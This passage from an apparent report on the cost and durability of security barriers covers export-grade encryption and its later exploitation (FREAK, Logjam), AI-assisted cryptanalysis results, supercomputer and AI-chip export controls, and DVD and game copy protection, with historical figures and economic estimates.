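The controls delayed strong encryption, which was much of their purpose. In 1996, a National Research Council committee reviewing encryption policy for Congress found that the controls had slowed its spread abroad and also made it less available in the United States, because many companies preferred to make one product for all their customers. Netscape instead made two versions of its browser, with 128-bit keys for Americans and 40-bit keys for everyone else. The strong version was hard enough to get that many Americans ended up with the weak one.

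An eight-year delay is a considerable success for an agency that intercepts messages. Nobody outside the government can say how useful the delay was, because the agencies don't publish which messages they read or what they learned from them. But the delay came from the legal part of the policy. Companies obeyed the trigger because they wanted to keep exporting, and users accepted the defaults. The barrier was supposed to protect those users from everyone except the government, and it failed almost from the start.

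The film and electronics industries chose a 40-bit key for DVDs in the same period. The section "Copy protection on DVDs and video games" covers the results.

### Export keys still in use in 2015

Software that companies had written to comply with the rules remained in use after the rules were repealed. Many web servers kept accepting export-grade keys so that old browsers could still connect. Modern browsers never requested such keys, so administrators had little reason to notice the setting or turn it off.

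In 2015 researchers disclosed FREAK, a flaw in browser software that let an attacker on the network make a modern browser fall back on a 512-bit export key. In March of that year, 15 years after the export rules were relaxed, 8.9 million secure web servers still supported export-grade RSA, or 26.3% of those that responded to a scan, according to Valenta and colleagues. Six months of publicity cut the number by 70%, to 2.6 million, or 7.7%, by September. Mail servers got less attention, and in September 1.5 million of them, or 30.8%, still accepted export-grade RSA. These figures count servers that an attacker might have exploited, and the number of actual victims is unknown.

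Logjam, disclosed a few months after FREAK, was a similar weakness in Diffie-Hellman, another method by which two computers agree on a key. It affected 8.4% of the million most popular websites. Most of the vulnerable servers relied on the same 512-bit number, so an attacker could do about a week of computing once and then break each connection in about a minute. The computing needed to break one connection from scratch was therefore a poor guide to the safety of any single site, because an attacker could reuse the initial week's work against thousands of them.

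The cost of breaking a 512-bit RSA key had meanwhile collapsed. In 1994 it would have taken an organization a few million dollars. Valenta and colleagues give the later history, ending with their own result:

| Year | Who or what did the work | Time to break a 512-bit RSA key |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Large academic project | 7 months |
| 2009 | One computer | 2.5 months |
| 2012 | One computer rented from Amazon | 72 hours |
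| 2015 | Many computers rented from Amazon | Under 4 hours, for $75 |

If "a few million" means $3 million, the price fell by a factor of 40,000 in 21 years, or about 1.66 a year, which is close to the 1.59 a year implied by Moore's law. The time fell faster than the price in the last few years because people could rent many machines for an afternoon, whereas the academics of 1999 had to assemble theirs.

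Amazon rented out spare capacity starting at $0.35 an hour for a 36-core machine, against a guaranteed rate of $1.78, but the researchers also couldn't launch as many machines at the lower price as they wanted. Even at the guaranteed rate, about five times as high, breaking a key would have cost less than $400, so the shortage didn't protect the keys' owners.

Some people were still choosing short keys for new purposes. Valenta and colleagues examined 11,637 public keys that recipients use to check mail servers' signatures and detect forged messages. They found 103 keys of 512 bits, 20 of 384 bits and one of only 128 bits, which their computer factored in about an eighth of a second. Whoever chose the 128-bit key may not have realized that this length is safe only for symmetric ciphers. In 2015 the Commerce Department's control list still applied export rules to RSA keys longer than 512 bits,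 even though a 512-bit key could by then be factored for about $75.

### When better mathematics lowers the cost

Moore's law is fairly predictable, so a designer can allow for it by adding bits to the key, but a better method of attack is much harder to plan for. Blaze and colleagues assumed in their figures that attackers had no shortcut and would have to try keys one by one, but they warned that cryptographers consider this "a rash assumption". Nobody can tell for certain by examining a cipher whether a shortcut exists. They wrote that many cryptographers would recommend keys at least twice as long as key search alone requires.

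HAWK shows how large the drop can be. It is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers, which could break RSA if anyone builds a large enough one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering it as a standard, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for the model. The supervising researcher was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and gave mostly practical guidance, such as how to keep track of ideas.

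The expected work of recovering a key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. Under Moore's law, cheaper chips would have taken 39 years to cut the cost of an attack by the same 26 bits, or 67-million-fold. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic's program can recover a HAWK-256 key in about three hours and 42 minutes on one 96-core server.

The designers had offered HAWK-256 only as a practice target for codebreakers. The estimated work needed to break the two versions meant for real use fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸², and both are still far beyond practical attack. Longer keys, the usual remedy, weren't attractive because HAWK's would have had to double in size, removing much of its advantage over competing schemes. In 1996, by contrast, a longer symmetric key added almost no burden for users. The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK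 the day after Anthropic published it, and no deployed system had to change.

Human cryptographers have caused sudden drops like this before. SIKE, another candidate in NIST's search for quantum-resistant standards, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop. AI changes the cost of looking for such weaknesses. A medium-sized company can already afford a $100,000 search, and if the price of running models at a fixed level of performance keeps falling by a factor of 5 a year, the same search would cost about $4,000 after two years. The search also needs less expertise than before, at least when the result is easy to check, as with the HAWK attack, which anyone can confirm by running it.

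Other results are harder to verify. The same model sped up the best attack on a weakened form of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used symmetric cipher, by a factor of 200 to 800. Anthropic says the model took a week to find and refine the attack, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The weakened form uses seven of the ten rounds of scrambling in 128-bit AES, and the attack would be impractical even against that. The same speedup against the full cipher would reduce its security by 8 to 10 bits out of 128, which is a good argument for the wide margins the panel recommended.

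Attacks on RSA also take less computation than they used to. In 2012 an internet standards document estimated that most operators of internet domains could safely use 1,024-bit keys for at least ten years. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents and a group of cryptographers found two ways to reduce the computation needed to attack keys of that length (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). According to the Chinese news site ifeng (*AI留给密码学的时间不多了*, 2026), the agents repeated an earlier forgery of RSA signatures, which works only under particular conditions, with 391 years of processor time instead of 1,380. That saves less than two bits. The second result matters more to an attacker with many targets because, after a large initial computation, each additional 1,024-bit key takes about a thirtieth of the computation that earlier methods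 of the same kind needed. Keys of 2,048 bits, the usual minimum today, remain secure against both.

AI can also lower the cost of an attack by doing the programming, without any new mathematics. In September 2026 the researcher Stephen Weis used Claude's help to factor an 896-bit number from a list of public challenges (Weis 2026, *RSA-896*). Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, explains that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics chips, and the job took ten days and about 30 chip-years. If the chips were H100s rented at the contract price of March 2026, they would have cost about $620,000.

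On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They did not say which systems are affected or how much an attack would cost, but they said there was no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so the affected systems have been easier to break than their users believed ever since they were adopted. NIST's new quantum-resistant standards rely on different mathematics and are not affected.

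Most large organizations were already planning to move to those standards because of quantum computers. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026) after the HAWK result, thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the replacements are getting their hardest tests while people are still choosing them. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own migrations forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Other organizations will probably take longer, and some will leave the old methods enabled for compatibility, as millions of server operators did with export-grade keys.

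## Export limits on fast computers and AI chips

The US government limited exports of fast computers during the same years that it limited exports of encryption. From 1991 to 2006, the Commerce Department rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and American companies needed a license to sell machines above a certain rating to countries such as China and Russia. The limit was a trigger, since it determined which sales needed the government's permission. It is the closest precedent for a compute threshold in AI law, but MTOPS measure how fast a computer can work, whereas an AI training threshold is based on the total number of operations used to train a model.

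Officials mainly wanted to slow other countries' weapons programs. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) explain in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* that the designers of the first atomic bombs used slide rules, but designing more sophisticated weapons requires much faster computers. A country that has already tested nuclear weapons can also replace some later tests with simulations, which makes its progress harder to detect.

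### How officials rated a computer

The Commerce Department office that issued the licenses published its formula. In the version in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), the calculation has three steps. The first is to find the rate R at which each processor does arithmetic. For floating-point numbers, R is 1 divided by the time in microseconds that an addition or a multiplication takes, whichever is faster. The second step adjusts R for the length of the numbers:

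TP = R × (1/3 + W/96)

where TP is the processor's theoretical performance and W is the number of bits in each number. A 64-bit operation gets full credit and a 32-bit operation gets two-thirds. The third step adds up the processors, starting with the fastest:

Rating = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

The C terms discounted the added processors, because 100 processors working together rarely do 100 times the work of one. For processors with separate memories and fast connections, C was 0.75 for the 2nd to the 32nd processor, 0.60 up to the 64th, 0.45 up to the 256th and 0.30 after that.

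For example, a processor that added two 64-bit numbers in a hundredth of a microsecond had a rating of 100 MTOPS. A machine containing 64 of them with fast connections had a rating of 100 + 31 × 75 + 32 × 60, or 4,345. But under a note to the formula, exporters were not to add together computers that communicated over a local network. This exclusion became the limit's biggest weakness, because 64 separate computers, each with one of these processors, had a rating of only 100 apiece, even if the buyer planned to connect them on arrival.

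The rating was also a rough guide to what a computer could do. GAO's *Export Controls* points out that the rating indicated raw speed, not how well a given machine performed on a given task. (GAO is the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress.) Experts who met in 1997 found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

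### Country tiers and a rising limit

In 1992 the Commerce Department defined a supercomputer as any machine of 195 MTOPS or more. Only a few existed, and American companies made almost all of them. The department raised the figure to 1,500 in 1994 after negotiating with Japan, the other main producer, though the US had wanted 2,000.

A larger reform came in January 1996. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) sorted every country into one of four tiers:

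- Tier 1, which included Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia, could buy computers of any speed without a license.
- Tier 2, which included South Korea, Poland and South Africa, could buy machines of up to 10,000 MTOPS.
- Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel, had a limit of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones.
- Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and North Korea, could buy almost nothing.

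Officials chose 7,000 because they expected computers of that speed to be widely available within two years. They had also found that machines of 10,000 MTOPS or more had a significant number of strategic uses. The limit for Tier 3 soon rose above 10,000 MTOPS.

| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | New definition agreed with Japan |
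| January 1996 | Tier 3: 7,000 civilian, 2,000 military | Machines of 7,000 expected to be common within two years |
| August 1999 | Tier 3: 12,300 civilian; 6,500 military from January 2000 | Machines up to 6,500 already too common to control |
| March 2000 | Tier 3: 20,000 civilian; 12,500 military from August 2000 | Faster processors; machines up to 12,500 widely available |
| August 2000 | Tier 3: 28,000 for all buyers | Eight-processor machines of 26,000 expected in early 2001 |
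| January 2001 | Tier 3: 85,000 | Widespread availability, including clusters of personal computers |
| January 2002 | Tier 3: 190,000 | 32-processor servers expected in early 2002 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | New measure |

The first two rows date from before the tiers existed, when lower licensing limits also applied to many countries. Tier 2's limit also rose, reaching 45,000 MTOPS in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000). Three months later the government moved all the Tier 2 countries into Tier 1, which removed their limit.

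The civilian limit for Tier 3 rose 27-fold between August 1999 and January 2002. Under Moore's law, computing per dollar would have tripled in that time. Much of the difference was catching up, because officials had left the limit at 7,000 for the previous three and a half years. Over the six years from January 1996, computing per dollar would have risen 16-fold under Moore's law, and the growing number of processors in each machine probably explains much of the remaining increase.

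### The waiting period

Congress worried that presidents were raising the limit too easily. In a defense act passed in November 1997, it required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country, even when the sale needed no license. If the Commerce, Defense, Energy or State Department objected within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a license. The president could raise the notification level only after sending Congress a justification and waiting 180 days. The justification had to cover whether other countries sold such computers, what military uses the computers had, and how those uses would affect national security.

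The wait applied only to notification, so the administration could still change the civilian licensing limit immediately. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) did so, allowing companies to sell a 12,000-MTOPS computer to a civilian buyer in China without a license. For almost six more months, though, they had to give notice of any sale above 2,000 MTOPS.

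Officials had meanwhile promised to review the limits every six months, about as long as the wait itself. According to a Federal Register notice (2000), the notification level was to rise to 12,500 MTOPS on August 14, 2000. Sixteen days later, the president announced that it would rise again, to 28,000. That level took effect in February 2001 and lasted 22 days. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) replaced it with 85,000 from March 20. By then Congress had cut the wait to 60 days.

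### Ordinary computers near the limit

Without several of these increases, ordinary computers would have fallen under the licensing system. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor was rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, so a single chip exceeded the limit that had applied to military buyers in Tier 3 until that January. The industry expected a 6,100-MTOPS processor that fall. In 2004 most new desktop computers were rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, and many exceeded even the 1996 limit for civilians.

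In 1999 Apple used the limit to advertise its Power Mac G4 desktop. It showed the computer surrounded by tanks and told viewers that, for the first time, the government had classified a personal computer as a weapon.

A computer did not have to be fast by the standards of the day to be useful for military work. McLoughlin and Fergusson cite a frequently told anecdote that engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced US fighter plane, on a 958-MTOPS Cray supercomputer. Manufacturers later sold Pentium multiprocessor chips in bulk that were about four times as fast.

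Officials kept the best-known limits up to date but missed some others. They raised the main limit several times but left a figure of 500 MTOPS in the rules on how quickly agencies had to process applications. Until 2006, separate anti-terrorism controls had a threshold of 6 MTOPS, about the speed of Intel's 386, a processor from the 1980s.

### Clusters of uncontrolled computers

The licensing limit applied to individual machines, but by the late 1990s people could connect many ordinary computers into a cluster that worked on one problem. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the limit for Tier 3 was 28,000. One cluster was at the Jawaharlal Nehru Centre, a research institute in India, a Tier 3 country. Buyers could get the components without a license and download some of the software for free,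 and universities around the world taught the programming. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, warned in an analysis that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

An even simpler way around the limit was to add processors after export. A company could ship a computer with four processor slots but only one processor, probably without needing a license. The buyer could then purchase three more processors, also without a license, and plug them in.

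Clusters had disadvantages. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said running one was harder than building it. Without software from a manufacturer, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data by hand, although this was less of a problem in countries where skilled labor was cheap. Some problems can't be divided among many computers, and some battlefield tasks need an answer faster than a cluster could give one.

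The State and Defense Departments still disagreed about clusters in 2002. The State Department thought clusters had made fast computers impossible to control, but a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had concluded that a cluster was not comparable in capability to a single high-performance machine. Both could be right, since a cluster could be worse than a supercomputer but good enough for most weapons work. The agency in charge of US nuclear weapons thought that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS would significantly help Chinese weapons designers. Even at a third of its rated performance, a 70,000-MTOPS cluster would have been more than twice that fast.

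Other buyers evaded the rule by getting controlled machines without a license. Russia reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers this way and installed them at the site where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. After two years of negotiations, Russia agreed to move them to a commercial computing center in the same town. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun computer to a Chinese military research institute, which returned it that November. US officials were supposed to check how Chinese buyers used their machines, but the Chinese government decided when the checks took place. By January 2002 about 700 checks were backlogged.

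### Did officials raise the limit too easily?

GAO repeatedly criticized the increases. The 1996 reform had relied on a government-commissioned Stanford University study, which concluded that officials could no longer control many fast computers. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the study lacked evidence for this. GAO testified that Tier 3 countries could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers, and that American manufacturers reported losing no sales there to foreign competitors. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) also faulted the justification for the January 2001 increase.

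The January 2002 increase has the weakest justification. The administration told Congress that ten companies would be selling servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors by early that year, which would make computers of nearly 190,000 MTOPS widely available. The claim came from the industry, and the Commerce Department did not verify it. When auditors contacted the ten companies for GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), only Unisys was making such a server. A market research firm's data showed that no company had shipped one in the first quarter.

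There also seems to have been little demand for an exemption. In 2001 companies applied for only 16 licenses for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and the government approved 15, including six for China. The license requirement therefore let officials review these sales but prevented almost none of them.

Defense officials told GAO that the market and their ability to control computers, rather than military usefulness, had determined the 190,000 figure. Computers at or below that level met 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs. The August 2000 justification was also incomplete. It covered 22 military uses, although an earlier government-sponsored study had listed 172 that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS.

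Supporters of the limit, whose views McLoughlin and Fergusson summarize, thought it was a strength that officials could raise a single number as computers improved and that every company and agency could use the same measure. Because there was no clearly better alternative, supporters preferred an imperfect benchmark to none.

Whether the system worked as intended depends on its purpose. If the aim was to have officials review sales of the few fastest machines, the limit had to rise with the market. Otherwise it would have covered office computers, and officials would have had far more applications to read. But if the aim was to keep a particular military capability from other countries, the government conceded with each increase that the limit no longer did so. A weapons calculation that needs 10,000 MTOPS doesn't become harmless when machines of that speed become common. In 2002 the administration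 raised the limit before machines of the new speed were widely available.

In 2000 and 2001, most outside reviewers recommended abandoning MTOPS, including GAO, the Defense Science Board (which advises the Pentagon) and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. The think tank went furthest, arguing that no measure of hardware could work and that the government should drop these controls. In January 2001 President Clinton also said he supported ending them, but the defense act required him to keep them.

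GAO's reviewers also heard proposals for limits that would rise automatically as computers got faster, so officials wouldn't have to keep revising them. One was to require a license only for computers fast enough to be among the 500 most powerful in the world. Another was to set the limit at a multiple of the speed of a mass-produced processor. A government official objected that a limit based on sales would have no connection to national security, though the 190,000-MTOPS limit had no such connection either.

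### The measure adopted in 2006

The government kept a limit but changed how it measured performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", which is measured in trillions of floating-point operations per second and counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. Under MTOPS, operations on shorter numbers had inflated the ratings of cheap processors by up to a factor of two.

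The new formula also weighted processors by design. Vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers and were typical of specialized supercomputers, had a weight of 0.9, while other processors had a weight of 0.3. With a limit of 0.75, a vector machine needed a license above about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and an ordinary one above 2.5 trillion.

This was largely a decision to stop trying to control clusters. Officials set the limit partly because Chinese clusters were already among the world's 500 fastest computers, and they focused on specialized machines that a few manufacturers built to order. That was probably the most they could enforce. Even so, GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the administration had again failed to give Congress the full analysis the law required.

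### Limits on AI chips

AI chips mostly do arithmetic on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which the 2006 formula doesn't count, so the Commerce Department needed a new measure when it restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. It multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip needed a license if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 did 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992.

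The second condition, on connection speed, targeted clusters, since developers train large models on thousands of connected chips. But the limits covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia made the A800 for Chinese customers, with the same processing speed as the A100 and a slower connection of 400 gigabytes per second.

In October 2023 the department dropped the connection speed from the test, so any data center chip with a score of 4,800 or more needed a license. To stop buyers from combining several smaller chips, the department added a measure called performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A chip with a score of 1,600 or more needed a license if its density was 5.92 or more. Further rules covered chips in between, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just outside them, with a score of 2,368 when the relevant cutoff was 2,400.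 Like the desktops of 1999, Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, exceeded a limit set for much larger machines. It scored about 5,300, so Nvidia made a slower version for China.

The government has since both tightened and loosened the limits. It stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and agreed to allow them again that summer. In January 2026 it began to consider, case by case, licenses for the H200, which scores more than three times the 2022 limit. The new curbs that Parekh reported in late November tightened access again.

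Smuggling is a bigger problem than it was for supercomputers, because AI chips are small and number in the millions. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little people outside the trade know about it.

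Chinese companies can also use chips without importing them. The 2022 and 2023 rules controlled the sale and shipment of chips but generally did not stop a company in China from renting the same chips in a data center abroad. If the November curbs free up capacity in the US, Chinese companies were probably renting some of it.

### A sales ban as a higher price

A ban on sales usually makes computing more expensive rather than unavailable. A buyer in China can pay a smuggler, rent chips abroad, use more of the slower legal chips, or buy from a Chinese manufacturer. The effect of the ban is the difference between the price of the cheapest option and the price everyone else pays. If the ban makes computing M times as expensive, the earlier formula for how long a barrier lasts gives a delay of ln(M)/ln(g) years, where g is again the factor by which costs fall each year.

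As a rough example, the Livermore analysis found that clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers, and that connecting the machines added 10 to 30% to their cost. A buyer who needed three times as many processors, plus the connections, would have paid 3.3 to 3.9 times as much. At the pace of Moore's law, that cost difference amounts to a delay of 2.6 to 2.9 years. The real delay was probably shorter, since personal computers usually cost less than supercomputers for the same rated speed.

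For AI, the delay depends heavily on which costs are falling. Suppose evading the ban doubles the price of chips. If only chips improve, by a factor of 1.49 a year, the buyer is 1.7 years behind. If algorithms also improve, by a factor of 3 a year, training a model to a fixed level of ability gets cheaper so quickly that the doubled price delays the buyer by less than six months.

This arithmetic assumes that the buyer can get as many chips as it can pay for, but a ban may also limit the quantity. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 6, 2026) compares Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more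 energy for the same work.

Horinger has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, so a training run that took Colossus 2 one month would take Horinger about 14 months. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after about 2.4 years Horinger could train an equally capable model in one month on the same chips. The comparison covers only one site in each country, and a developer might be able to divide a training run among several. But a larger budget would not close the gap quickly while Huawei makes so few chips, so China's shortage may last longer than one would expect from the price of a smuggled chip.

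## Copy protection on DVDs and video games

A company that smuggles AI chips pays a higher price for every chip it buys. Copy protection on films and games works differently, because only one person has to break it. That person can share an unprotected copy, or a program that makes them, so each further copy usually costs almost nothing, far less than the first break. This is a large part of why DVD copy protection failed. Game publishers still pay for copy protection, mainly because a few weeks of it can be worth the price.

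### How DVD players got their keys

The electronics industry introduced the DVD in 1996. Hollywood would not release its best films on DVD without copy protection, so the designers added the Content Scramble System (CSS) at the last minute. *Copyright and DRM*, a chapter of Anderson's (2020) textbook on computer security, uses CSS as an example of how not to do copy protection.

CSS had three layers of keys. A title key encrypted the film, and a disc key encrypted the title key. Each company that made players received one or more of about 400 player keys. Every disc carried about 400 copies of its disc key, each encrypted with a different player key. A player used its own key to recover the disc key, then the title key, and then the film, so any licensed player could play any disc without contacting anyone for permission.

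The system also gave the studios power over manufacturers, who had to sign a contract to get keys. One condition was region coding, which stopped a disc sold in America from playing on a European player. Buyers preferred players that let them turn region coding off. According to Anderson, every manufacturer therefore wanted to sell the second most insecure player, which would attract customers while Hollywood went after the maker of the most insecure one.

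The designers chose 40-bit keys to comply with the US export rules. A $400 card could already find a 40-bit key in about five hours. The CSS cipher was also badly designed, which cut its effective key length to 16 bits, or 65,536 possibilities. At the same speed, the card would try all of them in about two thousandths of a second.

A longer key would not have protected CSS, because every player contained a key, including programs that ran on ordinary PCs. The owner of a PC can examine any program on it, so the licensors made software companies disguise the relevant code. Intel once paid Anderson's group at Cambridge to spend two weeks trying to break a prototype. The group got about halfway, and Intel told its customers that Cambridge couldn't break it. Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, later spent a month on the code and broke it, so the protection was much weaker than the two-week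 test had made it look.

The licensors also had no good way to recover from a break. In principle, they could leave a leaked player key's entry off new discs, but then every player that relied on the key would stop playing new films, even for customers who had done nothing wrong. Discs already sold would remain unprotected. The cipher was also weak enough that one leaked key helped people find the others, and nobody could install a better cipher in players already sold.

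### DeCSS and the courts

In October 1999, a program called DeCSS, which removed the encryption from DVDs, appeared on an internet mailing list. Johansen had written it with two people who remain anonymous. Linux users had a reason other than piracy to want such a program. No licensed player existed for Linux, a free operating system, so they had to break CSS or switch to Windows to watch their own DVDs.

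The film studios sued in New York under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 law that bans breaking copy protection and distributing tools that do so. In August 2000 the court ordered the publisher of *2600*, a magazine for hackers, to stop posting DeCSS and linking to copies elsewhere, and an appeals court upheld the order in 2001. The defendants had argued that the law covered only measures that "effectively" control access, and that a 40-bit cipher was too weak to qualify. The judge rejected this argument, so the law continues to protect a barrier after it has become easy to break.

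In California, the association that licensed CSS sued under trade secret law and won a preliminary injunction in January 2000. An appeals court overturned it in 2004 because so many people had published DeCSS by then that CSS was probably no longer a secret. Norway prosecuted Johansen, but courts acquitted him at trial and again on appeal in 2003. Many people saw the American injunctions as censorship, so they put the code on T-shirts and in songs. Anderson thinks the lawsuits spread the code more widely.

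DVDs sold extremely well anyway. Disney was making most of its money from them by 2008, nine years after DeCSS. Slow internet connections happened to protect the studios for several years after their encryption failed. A 4-gigabyte film takes more than six days to send through a 56-kilobit modem, which most people still had in 2002, and about six hours over a 1.5-megabit broadband line. At 100 megabits per second, it takes about five minutes.

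### One break, many copies

Biddle, England and two colleagues at Microsoft explained the general problem in a 2002 paper, *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*. They used "darknet" to mean all the ways people share copies, from file-sharing programs to discs passed between friends. They assumed that some fraction of users will be able to get any widely sold work in a form they can copy, that users will copy it if they can and if it interests them, and that fast connections link users to each other.

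If all three hold, a work has to leak only once. A stronger lock can delay the first leak, but after that it does nothing to slow the spread of the copy. To put this in numbers, suppose the first break costs F, each copy costs c, and N people want one. The average cost per person is

F/N + c

Pay television gives a realistic figure for F. In the 1990s a British pirate, Chris Cary, paid a Canadian company $105,000 to work out the design of Sky TV's smartcards. That would be $105 each if divided among a thousand users, but only about 10 cents each among a million. Protection that cost ten times as much to break would still add only about a dollar per user among a million. But with 40-bit encryption, each new key cost about eight cents more to find, because finding one key didn't help find the next.

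Users rarely split the cost of breaking copy protection. Usually one person does the work, often for fun, and gives the result away. A publisher therefore has to deter the most capable and determined person, even if the protection would stop every ordinary customer. People who alter AI models and share the results online create a similar problem, which "The cost of removing safeguards from open-weight models" covers.

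Biddle and colleagues called a system "break once, break everywhere" if breaking one player lets people break all the others. Their main example of a weak system of this kind was CSS, the encryption used on DVDs. But they thought the design of the protection could matter less than how easily people can find and send copies. Even sophisticated protection is useless if copies reach everyone instantly, while weak protection works well if people share only within small isolated groups, because someone in each group has to break it again.

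This gave lawyers a more promising target than the person who first breaks the copy protection. They had already closed most of the central servers that offered music files, and then Napster, which kept a central index of its users' files. The paper predicted that small groups of friends would keep sharing if courts shut the global networks, and that popular works would spread quickly between groups with members in common. It did not cover military and personal secrets, which few people hold and which therefore leak in other ways.

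It also advised the entertainment industry to compete on convenience and price. A protected song is less useful to its buyer than a free pirated copy, so stronger protection can reduce legal sales.

### Keys that licensors can revoke

The designers of later systems wanted to be able to recover from a break, which satellite television companies already had a way to do. In one satellite system, Eurocrypt, the keys formed a tree. Each subscriber's smartcard held its own key, at the end of a branch, and the group keys along the path from that branch up to the master key, which controlled the broadcast.

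To shut out a stolen key, the company replaced the master key and every group key on the stolen card's path. It sent each replacement encrypted with keys that the other cards had and the stolen card didn't. This took at most two messages for each level of the tree. Ten million cards need 24 levels, because 2²⁴ is about 16.8 million, so the company could exclude one card with fewer than 50 messages. Television signals of the time could carry about ten such messages a second, so the change took about five seconds. Sending a separate message to every card would have taken more than 11 days.

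The Advanced Access Content System (AACS), published in 2005 for Blu-ray and HD DVD discs, organized players' keys in a tree. Every disc carried a block of data from which any player whose keys had not been revoked could calculate the key it needed. If someone extracted the keys from a player, the licensors could change the block on future discs so that those keys would not work on them. AACS also used 128-bit AES encryption, which nobody has broken by trying possible keys.

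AACS nevertheless failed sooner after its launch than CSS had. The first discs went on sale in the spring of 2006, and in December a programmer using the name muslix64 released software that could decrypt HD DVDs if the user supplied the right keys. People soon got those keys from player software on PCs. The extra 88 bits of key length made no difference, because the attackers never had to search for a key.

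The licensors revoked the compromised keys in April 2007, and owners of the affected programs had to install an update before they could play new films. The revocation worked as designed but gained almost no time, because in May people reported finding a replacement key about a week before the first discs that used it reached the shops.

AACS recovered from being broken better than CSS did. After DeCSS, pirates could copy any DVD without further research, but each time the AACS keys changed, they had to find new ones. Revoking keys could not protect discs already sold, however, and pirates still had to succeed only once per film.

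The same idea worked much better for pay television, because viewers needed fresh keys every few seconds. When an operator changed the system, forged cards stopped working and their owners lost the service. Anderson describes operators who waited to disable a pirate's cards until he had built up a large customer base, so that he would first drive out his rivals and then lose his reputation. But in mid-1995 Sky was losing 5% of its revenue to pirate cards, and replacing every genuine card cost several dollars per subscriber. Chips eventually improved until only a handful of laboratories could copy the cards, and the industry hired or watched many of those laboratories.

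### What a few weeks are worth to a game publisher

A satellite company needs protection for as long as it broadcasts, but a game publisher may need it only for the first few weeks after release, when most sales occur. Many publishers of PC games use Denuvo, a product of an Austrian company owned by Irdeto. It makes a game's program harder to alter, so that pirates can't easily remove the check for a paid copy.

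In *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*, William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, estimated how much this protection is worth. According to heise's *Games*, he studied 86 games that used Denuvo and were released on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Pirates cracked some early, some late and some not at all. He compared the revenue of cracked games with that of similar games whose protection was still intact.

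This comparison works only if the timing of a crack is largely luck. If crackers went after the best games first, the cracked and uncracked games would have had different sales anyway. Volckmann looked for characteristics that might explain why some games were cracked sooner and found none. Expensive games and games with good reviews were not cracked faster than others.

WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) lists his estimates by the week in which a game is cracked. The last column applies them to an imaginary game that would earn $20 million if its protection held.

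| When pirates crack the game | Estimated loss of total revenue | Loss on a $20 million game |
|---|---|---|
| Release week | 20% | $4 million |
| Six weeks after release | 5% | $1 million |
| Twelve weeks after release | Almost none | Almost none |

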